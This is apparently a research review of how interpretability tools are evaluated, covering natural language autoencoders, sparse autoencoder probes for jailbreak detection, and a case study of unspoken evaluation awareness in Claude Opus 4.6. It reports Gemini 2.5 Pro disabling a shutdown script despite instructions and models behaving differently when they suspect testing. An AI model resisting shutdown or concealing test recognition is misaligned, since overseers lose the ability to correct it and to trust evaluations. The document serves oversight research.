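Hint tests can still show that a hint changed an answer, because that requires only comparing the answers, but their scores become harder to interpret. A model that writes nothing fails to mention the hint but doesn't give a false account, so researchers should count empty chains of thought separately from misleading ones. A good score is also less reassuring if the model can control its reasoning, because it could report harmless hints and leave out the ones that matter.

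METR's argument still holds for problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, but there are now fewer of them. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer.

The prediction test is the least affected, because it can score an explanation of an answer that the model reached without first writing out any reasoning. The Gemma 3 models don't write a chain of thought before answering, and their explanations did as well as those of the other families. But none of the 18 models had a clear incentive to misreport its reasons. Mayne and colleagues say that nobody knows how faithfulness in such conditions relates to faithfulness when a model is trying to hide something.

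Grounding also becomes harder to check. When a model doesn't write out its steps, its explanation may come from the activations behind the answer or from a general idea of how people answer such questions, as with Haiku's account of carrying the 1. OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations as an alternative, and Lindsey also wants to inspect them directly. Denamganaï's experiment on hints is somewhat encouraging because a simple classifier could detect a hint's influence from the activations. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, which people can only make for influences they have already thought of.

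## Can the tests be merged into one score?

A model's stated reasons can do well on the prediction test and fail the hint test. People choosing between explanation methods would still like to combine such results into one score. This works best when the scores rise and fall together, which they did not do during the training of natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

### Three judges for one description

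Lek and colleagues scored NLA descriptions with three judges. All three were the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each received different material.

| Judge | What it receives | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The description and a question with possible answers | How well it answers |
| Source support | The description and the original text | The share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
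| Writing | The description alone | The number of unclear, inconsistent or repetitive passages |

The utility judge has to answer questions about the text's properties, pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates, and predict whether the target model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification.

The researchers then trained NLAs in the standard way for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful but also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. Released NLAs have the same strengths and weaknesses. With the four from Anthropic, the utility judge picked the right continuation 97 to 99% of the time, but unsupported claims made up 55 to 75% of the text.

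To summarise the decline during training, Lek and colleagues use an index:

I = ½ (R / R₀ + D / D₀)

R is the share of unsupported claims, D is the number of writing defects per description, and R₀ and D₀ are their values before reinforcement learning. The correlation between this index and reconstruction quality was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations are weaker evidence about false claims than they seem. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, whatever the reason. The index is also an average, and most of its rise came from worse writing. D roughly doubled or tripled, while R rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, so R / R₀ stayed below 1.2.

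The score S, which compares the right description with the description of a closely related text, needs similar care. It adds how much the right description helps to how much the other one harms, each measured against having no description. During training, help rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49, while harm rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86.

These figures don't establish that training mainly made descriptions more misleading, because help has an upper limit and harm doesn't. There are only two possible answers, so a judge with no description gives each a probability of one half, and help can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the judge always gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer that fits the description it has, help is ln (0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 and harm is ln (0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61, although the judge reads both descriptions equally well.

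Source support doesn't measure faithfulness either, because the judge compares the description with the text, not with the target model. The judge skips claims about upcoming text or hidden computation, so a true claim that Claude is planning to write "rabbit" gets no credit. If a model wrongly inferred that a user was Russian, an accurate description of that inference would probably count as unsupported.

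### Is the conflict necessary?

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. The reconstructor makes a single guess at the activation, and a description can be informative without improving that guess.

Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. If the reconstructor then guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so writing "horizontal" does not reduce the average error.

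The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, which it must remove using the description. If the noisy arrow lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose right. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels, so it favors descriptions that rule out possibilities, even when they don't change the best single guess.

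| Target model | Training | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims without support | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
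| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA was up to one point worse at identifying continuations. It was better at predicting the target model's behaviour for Gemma and worse for the other two models. These losses are small compared with the fall of 8 to 17 points in unsupported claims, so descriptions can improve without a matching rise in invented claims.

It is less clear why Flow-NLA helps. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward doesn't require claims to agree with the text. They also made other changes, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the latest one. Even with Flow-NLA, most claims have no support.

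### Better reconstruction without better tools

Research on sparse autoencoders had a related problem. For several years, researchers compared designs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of active features, and newer designs did better. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and would have progressed faster with a different measure. Perfect reconstruction would be excellent, but the team could not tell how much a somewhat smaller error helped.

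In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained some classifiers on a few autoencoder features and others, called linear probes, on the raw activations, then tested them all on kinds of jailbreak not in the training data. They expected the autoencoder features to do well because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features has less room to learn accidental patterns.

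The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers with about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. A single feature was not enough even for the training examples. Training the autoencoders further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes also did worse on new jailbreaks when Smith and colleagues trained them on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which helps to explain the failure. The autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmful intent. A reconstruction score covers everything in an activation, so it can be high even when the information a user needs is missing.

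In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple baselines matched autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding faults in datasets. They repeatedly saw encouraging results disappear once they found a strong baseline. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical performance. On SAEBench, a collection of tests released in 2025, gains on the usual scores also did not reliably lead to gains on practical tasks.

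These comparisons give linear probes one advantage, because someone had already decided what to look for and collected labelled examples. Autoencoders don't need labels. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers corrected this before the main experiment. They think they could have found the problem without an autoencoder, given more time.

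### Averages, minimums and profiles

Suppose two methods get these scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Grounding | Faithfulness | New inputs | Utility | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Method B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The averages are equal, but method A helps its users while almost always misdescribing the network. If its score of 0.1 were for utility instead, A would be accurate but help almost nobody, and its average would still be 0.7. A developer might reject the misleading version but be willing to give the unhelpful one to a specialist.

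An average makes sense when a gain on one part can make up for a loss on another, and when the parts have comparable units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide an example in their definition of an explanation that is hard to vary. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that generates E. Both terms can be in bits, so adding a clause is worthwhile only if it improves the fit to the data by more bits than the clause takes up. There is no such exchange rate between an accurate account of a mechanism and an hour of an auditor's time.

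Even the average score on a single test depends on how the researcher weights the features. Researchers often score the labels of randomly chosen autoencoder features and report the mean. Smith and colleagues object that this gives very common features no more weight than rare ones. Suppose 90 features are each active on one token in 1,000 and have labels that score 0.9, while 10 features are each active on one token in 10 and have labels that score 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.83. The average weighted by how often each feature is active is 0.26, which is closer to the label quality someone would find when looking up the features active on an ordinary sentence.

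Minimum thresholds avoid the problem with method A. A rule that every score must be at least 0.6 accepts B and rejects A. But the rule ignores all differences above 0.6, and someone has to justify that number for each test. Requiring a pass on every test also rejects more good explanations. If each of four tests wrongly rejects a good explanation 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 34% of good explanations will fail at least one.

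Listing every score separately loses the least information. It often leaves the choice between methods to the reader, but sometimes the choice is clear. For Gemma, Flow-NLA did better than standard training on unsupported claims, writing and predicting behaviour, and equally well on continuations. It did worse only on questions about the text, by 0.4 points, so only a reader who gave that difference very heavy weight would prefer standard training.

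### Training a method on its own score

A score can become misleading once researchers train a method to improve it. Suppose that late in an NLA's training R / R₀ is 1.15 and D / D₀ is 2, so the index I is about 1.58. A team then trains the NLA to lower the index, and it learns to write flawlessly without changing its claims. D falls to zero and the index falls to 0.58, below its starting value of 1. The claims are still less reliable than they were at the start, and the better writing probably makes them easier to believe.

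Nanda and colleagues warn about this effect, known as Goodhart's law. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark but still miss any model that deceives people more carefully.

Adding the neglected test to the reward can cause new problems. One could reward an NLA for claims that the text supports, but Lek and colleagues think this would bias descriptions away from information found only in the activations. The verbalizer could get a perfect support score by restating the text, without mentioning a rhyme that the model had planned but not yet written.

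Keeping some tests out of training altogether is safer. Before Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues tried a reward that compared each real activation with 16 samples generated by the reconstructor. Reconstruction improved, with the fraction of variance explained rising from 32% to 50%. But a check that was not part of the reward showed that the samples were becoming too similar to each other. Outside the main directions of variation, their variance fell from 96% to 78% of the variance of real activations, so the team abandoned the reward.

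### Benchmarks, real problems and explanatory virtues

Without a shared benchmark, every research team can choose a score on which its own method does well. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, tests all methods on the same models and tasks, with the same scoring rules. One unwelcome result was that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables of an algorithm inside a network.

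But MIB reports more than one score. It has separate tracks for finding circuits and finding variables, and it scores circuits both on how well they perform the task and on how closely they match the full model. The circuit for choosing between two names favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small did, so it would score higher on performance but lower on closeness. The argument for benchmarks therefore mainly supports testing under shared conditions, which can produce several comparable scores as easily as one.

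Nanda and colleagues think researchers should judge which methods are worth developing by whether they lead to progress on real problems. Since researchers can't yet study the future systems that concern them most, they should choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress on the real problem.

Their team followed this approach when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and comply. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there, without studying the model's activations. The explanation had led to a prediction that could have failed, and it also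 gave them a way to fix the behaviour.

A critic argued in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can predict their uses. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true, but expect researchers to do plenty of curiosity-driven work anyway because they enjoy it. The autoencoder results support the pragmatic side, since the team was unsure whether the tools were improving even after years of better reconstruction scores.

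Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate misbehaviour by Claude and other systems, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An explanation is useful here only if it is correct, because a convincing but false one would lead investigators to stop looking and leave the fault in place.

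Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging an explanation by several virtues, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They require an explanation of a network's mechanism to make testable predictions and describe a chain of causes. Among explanations that meet both requirements, they consider the most important virtues to be simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, which is success on observations that were not available when someone devised the explanation.

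Some of these virtues would be invisible in an ordinary accuracy score. One is co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than separately:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)]

Suppose an explanation implies that a model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and that one component answers both, so the model must get both right or both wrong. The probability of two right answers is then 50%, compared with 25% if the answers were independent. If the model gets both right, the explanation scores ln(0.5 / 0.25), or about 0.69, for the connection it proposed.

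This approach's weakness is that it doesn't specify how to weigh simplicity against fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer the explanation with more virtues when all else is equal, which is rarely the case. In practice, their framework combines two thresholds with a profile.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a unified framework with five dimensions of evaluation and a protocol for using them together. According to their review, a common framework would help because researchers on language and on images studied similar questions about networks for years, often as separate fields, and because standards are still changing. If papers used the same dimensions, readers could see which tests each paper had left out, even if the dimensions were never added into one score.

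### Can usefulness stand in for faithfulness?

None of these positions depends on a single overall score. They disagree more about why usefulness matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness on a practical task as one form of fruitfulness, and so as a sign that an explanation is true. Nanda and colleagues treat solving the problem as the goal, and accept an incomplete understanding if it is enough to solve the problem.

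The difference matters little while conditions stay the same. Suppose a classifier meant to flag harmful requests responds to closing brackets instead, as classifiers in the jailbreak study might have done if nobody had corrected the formatting. In testing, 95% of prompts are either harmful with a closing bracket or harmless without one. An auditor who believes the classifier detects harmful intent will predict its decisions correctly 95% of the time. The true explanation would raise this to 100%, but the improvement may not be worth the effort of finding it.

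Then users change how they format their prompts, and the match between brackets and harm falls to 50%. The auditor's predictions are no better than guesses, while the true explanation still predicts every decision. The earlier utility score of 95% did not reveal this risk, but a faithfulness test that removed the brackets and left the requests unchanged would have revealed it.

Higher stakes can also change whether an explanation is worth using, even if the inputs and its accuracy stay the same. Suppose an explanation saves an auditor one hour in each of 99 investigations and misleads them in the hundredth. If the mistake takes 20 hours to fix, the explanation saves 79 hours overall. If it takes 500 hours, because a company has to withdraw and repair a model, the explanation adds 401 hours of work overall.

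Nanda and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They advise researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at a proxy task without serving the real goal, and to test on different kinds of input. The jailbreak study did so by holding back some of the jailbreaks. A utility test on deliberately changed inputs can partly replace a faithfulness test, and it may catch problems that nobody would have thought to test directly. For example, only someone who already suspected the brackets would think to remove them.

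The harder cases are the ones nobody can test in advance, such as a model that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. Supporters of faithfulness want an account of the mechanism that would let them predict how the model will behave in such cases. A pragmatist can answer that this account has passed tests only in ordinary cases. That is a fair objection to overconfidence in any mechanism, but it applies equally to utility scores, which come from the same ordinary cases and provide less information about why a method worked in them.

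## How do the tests apply to a real claim about a frontier model?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Developers usually look for such recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) suggested two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, "believed they were being tested more often than they let on". The detailed evidence comes from Opus 4.6.

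In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude will blackmail him. In one transcript Claude declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions of Claude's activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

### How the measurement works

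Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. An AI grader then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. A separate grader checked whether Claude itself had mentioned a test.

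The hardest part was separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe the task's format or subject. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness because SWE-bench is a set of programming problems for comparing AI models, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

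The any-of-50 rule makes the rate hard to interpret. If the grader flags each description with probability q, and the descriptions are independent, the chance that it flags the transcript is

P = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

When q is 0.6%, P is 26% with the 50 tokens sampled, but it would be 6% with 10 tokens and 70% with 200. The rate therefore depends on how many tokens the researchers sample and is not the probability that Claude assigns to being in a test. A passing suspicion also counts as much as one that lasts for the whole reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. Even then, 50 tokens cover a much smaller share of a long reply than of a short one.

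The rule also magnifies the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Agreement on 186 descriptions can't rule out an error rate that low. Transcripts from ordinary use are a better check. Anthropic reports that the measure flagged less than 1% of real Claude.ai conversations, which by the same calculation means the grader flagged fewer than about one description in 5,000. False alarms must therefore be rare in ordinary chats, though they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

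### What the measure found

The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Claude never mentioned a test on 7 of those 10. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files.

For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts in which Anthropic's staff used Claude for programming. Both conversations were about designing evaluations, so the NLA may mention evaluations because they are the topic, whether or not Claude thinks it is in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as a rough noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. SWE-bench Verified is still clearly different from ordinary programming, but an evaluation with a rate just above 5% isn't.

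The researchers then tried to change how strongly Claude suspected a test. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and those on a matched prompt, then added or subtracted that difference while Claude worked. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. Two of the six were sets of exam-style questions on which Claude never mentioned a test.

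They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The blackmail test was the exception to the general pattern, because the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Claude mentioned a test. It was also the only evaluation on which Claude did so in more than 5% of transcripts. Part of the reason for the low NLA measure is that the replies ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 could easily miss a short remark. But even at tokens next to Claude's remarks about a test, the descriptions didn't mention one. This is a serious failure, because these remarks are the best available evidence of when Claude recognised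 the test.

Using a different tool, an activation oracle, Anthropic found very high rates of unspoken awareness on the blackmail test under the same any-of-50 rule. It reported this in the system card for Opus 4.6, which describes tests run before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle answers a question about the activation, so the question can suggest an answer. That might explain the higher rates, but the two measures can't both be good estimates of how often Claude recognised the test.

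### Do the words come from Claude's activations?

The verbalizer receives one activation at a time and never the transcript, so it can't copy the word "evaluation" from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer this method to asking Claude afterwards whether it was in a test, because Claude could answer dishonestly or the question could lead it to connect clues it hadn't put together while replying.

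The UK's AI Security Institute asked models afterwards whether they had been evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked, but mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time. For the earlier Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.5% and 11.0%. This supports Anthropic's claim without relying on an NLA, although the question itself may have prompted some of the recognition.

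The verbalizer may still add information that isn't in the activation, since it began as a copy of Claude. Suppose an activation represents only a bug report about a well-known piece of software. The verbalizer might have learned that SWE-bench contains such reports and write "swebench", even though the activation doesn't represent the benchmark. The warm start could encourage this, because the instructions for its summaries suggested mentioning signs of genre, among other things. One of the flagged descriptions, "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context", fits those instructions well.

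A useful check would be to delete every mention of evaluations from the descriptions and ask another copy of Claude whether each came from a test. If that copy could tell, the verbalizer could have guessed too.

### A belief, or a familiar format?

Anthropic claims that Claude believed it was in a test. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside Claude differs between evaluations and ordinary use. But they argue that a state representing artificial prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to all three comparisons in the same way as a belief about being tested. This illustrates their general point that one can identify a state without correctly describing what it does.

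Their reading fits some of the evidence well. "Consistent with swebench task format" is a remark about format, even though the grader counted it as awareness. Rewriting the chemistry question also removed its lettered answer options, which made the prompt both more realistic and less like a benchmark. Their reading fits the blackmail transcript less well, because "designed to manipulate me" describes someone's purpose, but NLAs often invent details of that kind.

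Recognising a test question is different from believing that someone is testing the model, since a student might paste in an exam question for help. A single rate of "evaluation awareness" combines the two. Donnelly and colleagues counted remarks about each separately in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the reasoning included a remark that the text looked like a test question in 34.5% of cases, and never included a suggestion that someone was evaluating the model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it included the first kind of remark in 0.5% of cases and the second in 14%.

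Format has misled researchers before. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a linear probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. A second probe, trained on evaluations and ordinary requests in both formats, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. This is encouraging, but the evaluation prompts in casual format all came from one collection of dialogues, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that collection.

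*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts to test whether open models could themselves tell evaluations from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B had scored 0.644 on an earlier set of transcripts, where format and purpose went together, but it scored 0.491 on these prompts, where they didn't. The best of 32 models reached only 0.622. The results make the rival reading plausible, but they don't show that it is right about Opus 4.6, because these models are much weaker than Claude.

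Anthropic also tested whether the state affects Claude's behaviour. Its system card reports that subtracting a vector associated with being tested made Claude moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse in automated audits, while subtracting random vectors had much smaller effects. In the blackmail test, Claude's rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector Anthropic subtracted. The system card also suggests that Claude may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would also consider this in ordinary use.

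### What the interventions can and can't show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude by adding the testing vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so a description that then mentions a test may only reflect what the researchers added. The experiment shows that the NLA can detect this direction, but it doesn't show that Claude uses the direction to represent a belief. Subtracting the vector is more informative, because it reduced mentions of tests that had appeared without any steering.

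The meaning of the vector is also uncertain. One prompt pair in the system card contrasts an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. Both prompts have the same format, which counts against the vector representing benchmark formatting, but the word "simulated" means it could represent artificiality. Steering with the system card's vector for fiction as opposed to reality would be a useful comparison. So would steering with random vectors, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the NLA measure only with its value in unsteered runs.

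The sixteen evaluations cover very different kinds of input, which is a strength. But the results cover only one model and one NLA, which reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. About 95% of the NLA's training text resembled ordinary web text and books, while many of the evaluations are long transcripts of Claude using tools. This difference may partly explain the failure on the blackmail test.

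### Would it help an auditor?

NLAs helped agents find a hidden objective in the auditing game, but an auditor of Opus 4.6 must instead decide how far to trust each test result. The measure provides information for that decision even where Claude's own remarks don't. An auditor could use it to choose which evaluations to make more realistic first.

It would be more useful if it also predicted which results would change in ordinary use, but there is some reason to doubt that it could. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations showed things the model couldn't reliably report when asked, such as a writer's native language. But when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, neither longer training nor better NLA designs helped much. An NLA might therefore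 show that Claude recognised a test without showing whether this changed what Claude did.

The length of the descriptions also limits the measure, since 50 of them come to about 25,000 tokens for each transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens so one description could cover a longer passage. This made it easier to detect that Qwen was inventing facts, which showed up throughout the invented passage, but harder to detect a secret word that showed up mainly at one point. Averaging would therefore help with the blackmail test only if Claude's suspicion lasts for many tokens.

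The problem has continued since Opus 4.6. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and says that the model does not always mention this awareness.

### Controls that should score low

The measure passes the main negative control, which is ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks. These are a harder control because they resemble safety tests. Rates on all the controls were low but not zero.

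These controls would catch an NLA that mentions tests at random, but not one that mentions them whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary chats in six models, and that a random probe could not. This comparison shows that not every direction separates the prompts, but a probe that detects only format would also easily beat a random one. Checking whether a probe detects only format requires ordinary requests written in benchmark format, like Devbunova's.

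Researchers could also use a model that visibly signals when it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. The training documents described a fictional family of models that use the symbol this way. On HarmBench, the model never added the symbol without a system prompt, and added it to 5% of answers when they told it in the system prompt that it belonged to that family. The rate rose to 94% when they also told it that it was being evaluated, and fell to zero when they told it that it wasn't.

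They then used three kinds of tool to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. Even at the best position in the text, the best linear probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, where guessing would score 0.5. The best activation oracle setting scored 0.63. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely output words, scored 0.72. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, which would be a good next step. The symbol is an imperfect label because the model rarely used it on tasks involving tools, even when told it was being evaluated.

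### An experiment to separate the two readings

The following proposed experiment builds on Devbunova's design but doesn't come from a published study. Researchers would write each of several hundred tasks in two formats, as a benchmark question with lettered options and as a casual message. They would then add background that implies either a test or a real request, using the same words for both. One version could be "The evaluation ended yesterday and live customer requests start today", and the other "Live customer requests ended yesterday and the evaluation starts today". An NLA that only picks up words from the prompt should mention evaluations about equally often with both versions.

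| Prompt | Mentions of a test if the state represents belief | Mentions of a test if the state represents format |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, background implies a test | High | High |
| Benchmark format, background implies a real request | Low | High |
| Casual format, background implies a test | High | Low |
| Casual format, background implies a real request | Low | Low |

The researchers could check for artificiality by presenting contrived plots like Kyle's either as a test or as a scene that a novelist wants help with. The rates should differ between the two framings if the state represents belief, but both should be high if it represents artificiality.

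The researchers should report the share of descriptions that mention a test, instead of using the any-of-50 rule. The grader shouldn't know which version of the prompt Claude saw. The researchers should also check that Claude believes the background information, for example by asking it after some replies. If Claude suspects a test in every version, the experiment can't distinguish between the readings.

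In a second stage, the researchers would test behaviour by finding something that Claude does differently when the background implies a test. They would edit the NLA descriptions from "evaluation" to "real request" and steer Claude with the difference, keeping the prompt the same. For comparison, they would also steer with an edit from "multiple-choice question" to "chat message". If the state represents belief, the first edit should make Claude act as it does on real requests, and the second should have little effect.

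Šekrst and Geld could still object to the word "belief", since a representation of the background information might produce the same results. But the experiment would show whether the state tracks a prompt's apparent purpose across formats and whether it affects what Claude does, which matters more to a developer than what the state is called.

### A template for reporting an explanation

Šekrst and Geld propose that reports on NLA descriptions separate the part that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They also want researchers to publish the error rate for claims they can check, and to require stronger evidence for audits than for exploration. The table combines these proposals with the tests above and applies them to Opus 4.6. The first column would stay the same for another explanation.

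| What to report | Evidence for Opus 4.6 | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation identifies | A state that differs between evaluations and ordinary use | The same result on other models and layers |
| What it says the state does (hypothesis) | Represents Claude's belief that it is in a test | An experiment that separates belief from format and artificiality |
| Grounding | The verbalizer sees one activation and no transcript | A check on what the verbalizer could guess |
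| Scoring rule | Any of 50 random tokens; suitable only for comparisons | The share of descriptions flagged |
| Interventions | Steering with a testing vector; more realistic prompts | Random and fiction vectors; realism changed without changing format |
| Inputs | 16 evaluations, ordinary chats and programming | More tokens from long replies |
| Known failures | Missed awareness that Claude stated in the blackmail test | An explanation of the miss |
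| Error rate on checkable claims | About a third of claims about a text's themes were implausible | An error rate for claims about Claude's reasoning |
| Usefulness, with baseline | Flags evaluations on which Claude's own remarks reveal nothing | Evidence that it predicts changes in behaviour |
| Negative controls | Flagged under 1% of chats and 2 of 50 programming transcripts | Real requests in benchmark format; a model with known answers |
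| Uses the evidence supports | Choosing which evaluations to make more realistic | Much stronger evidence before treating a low rate as proof that Claude is unaware |
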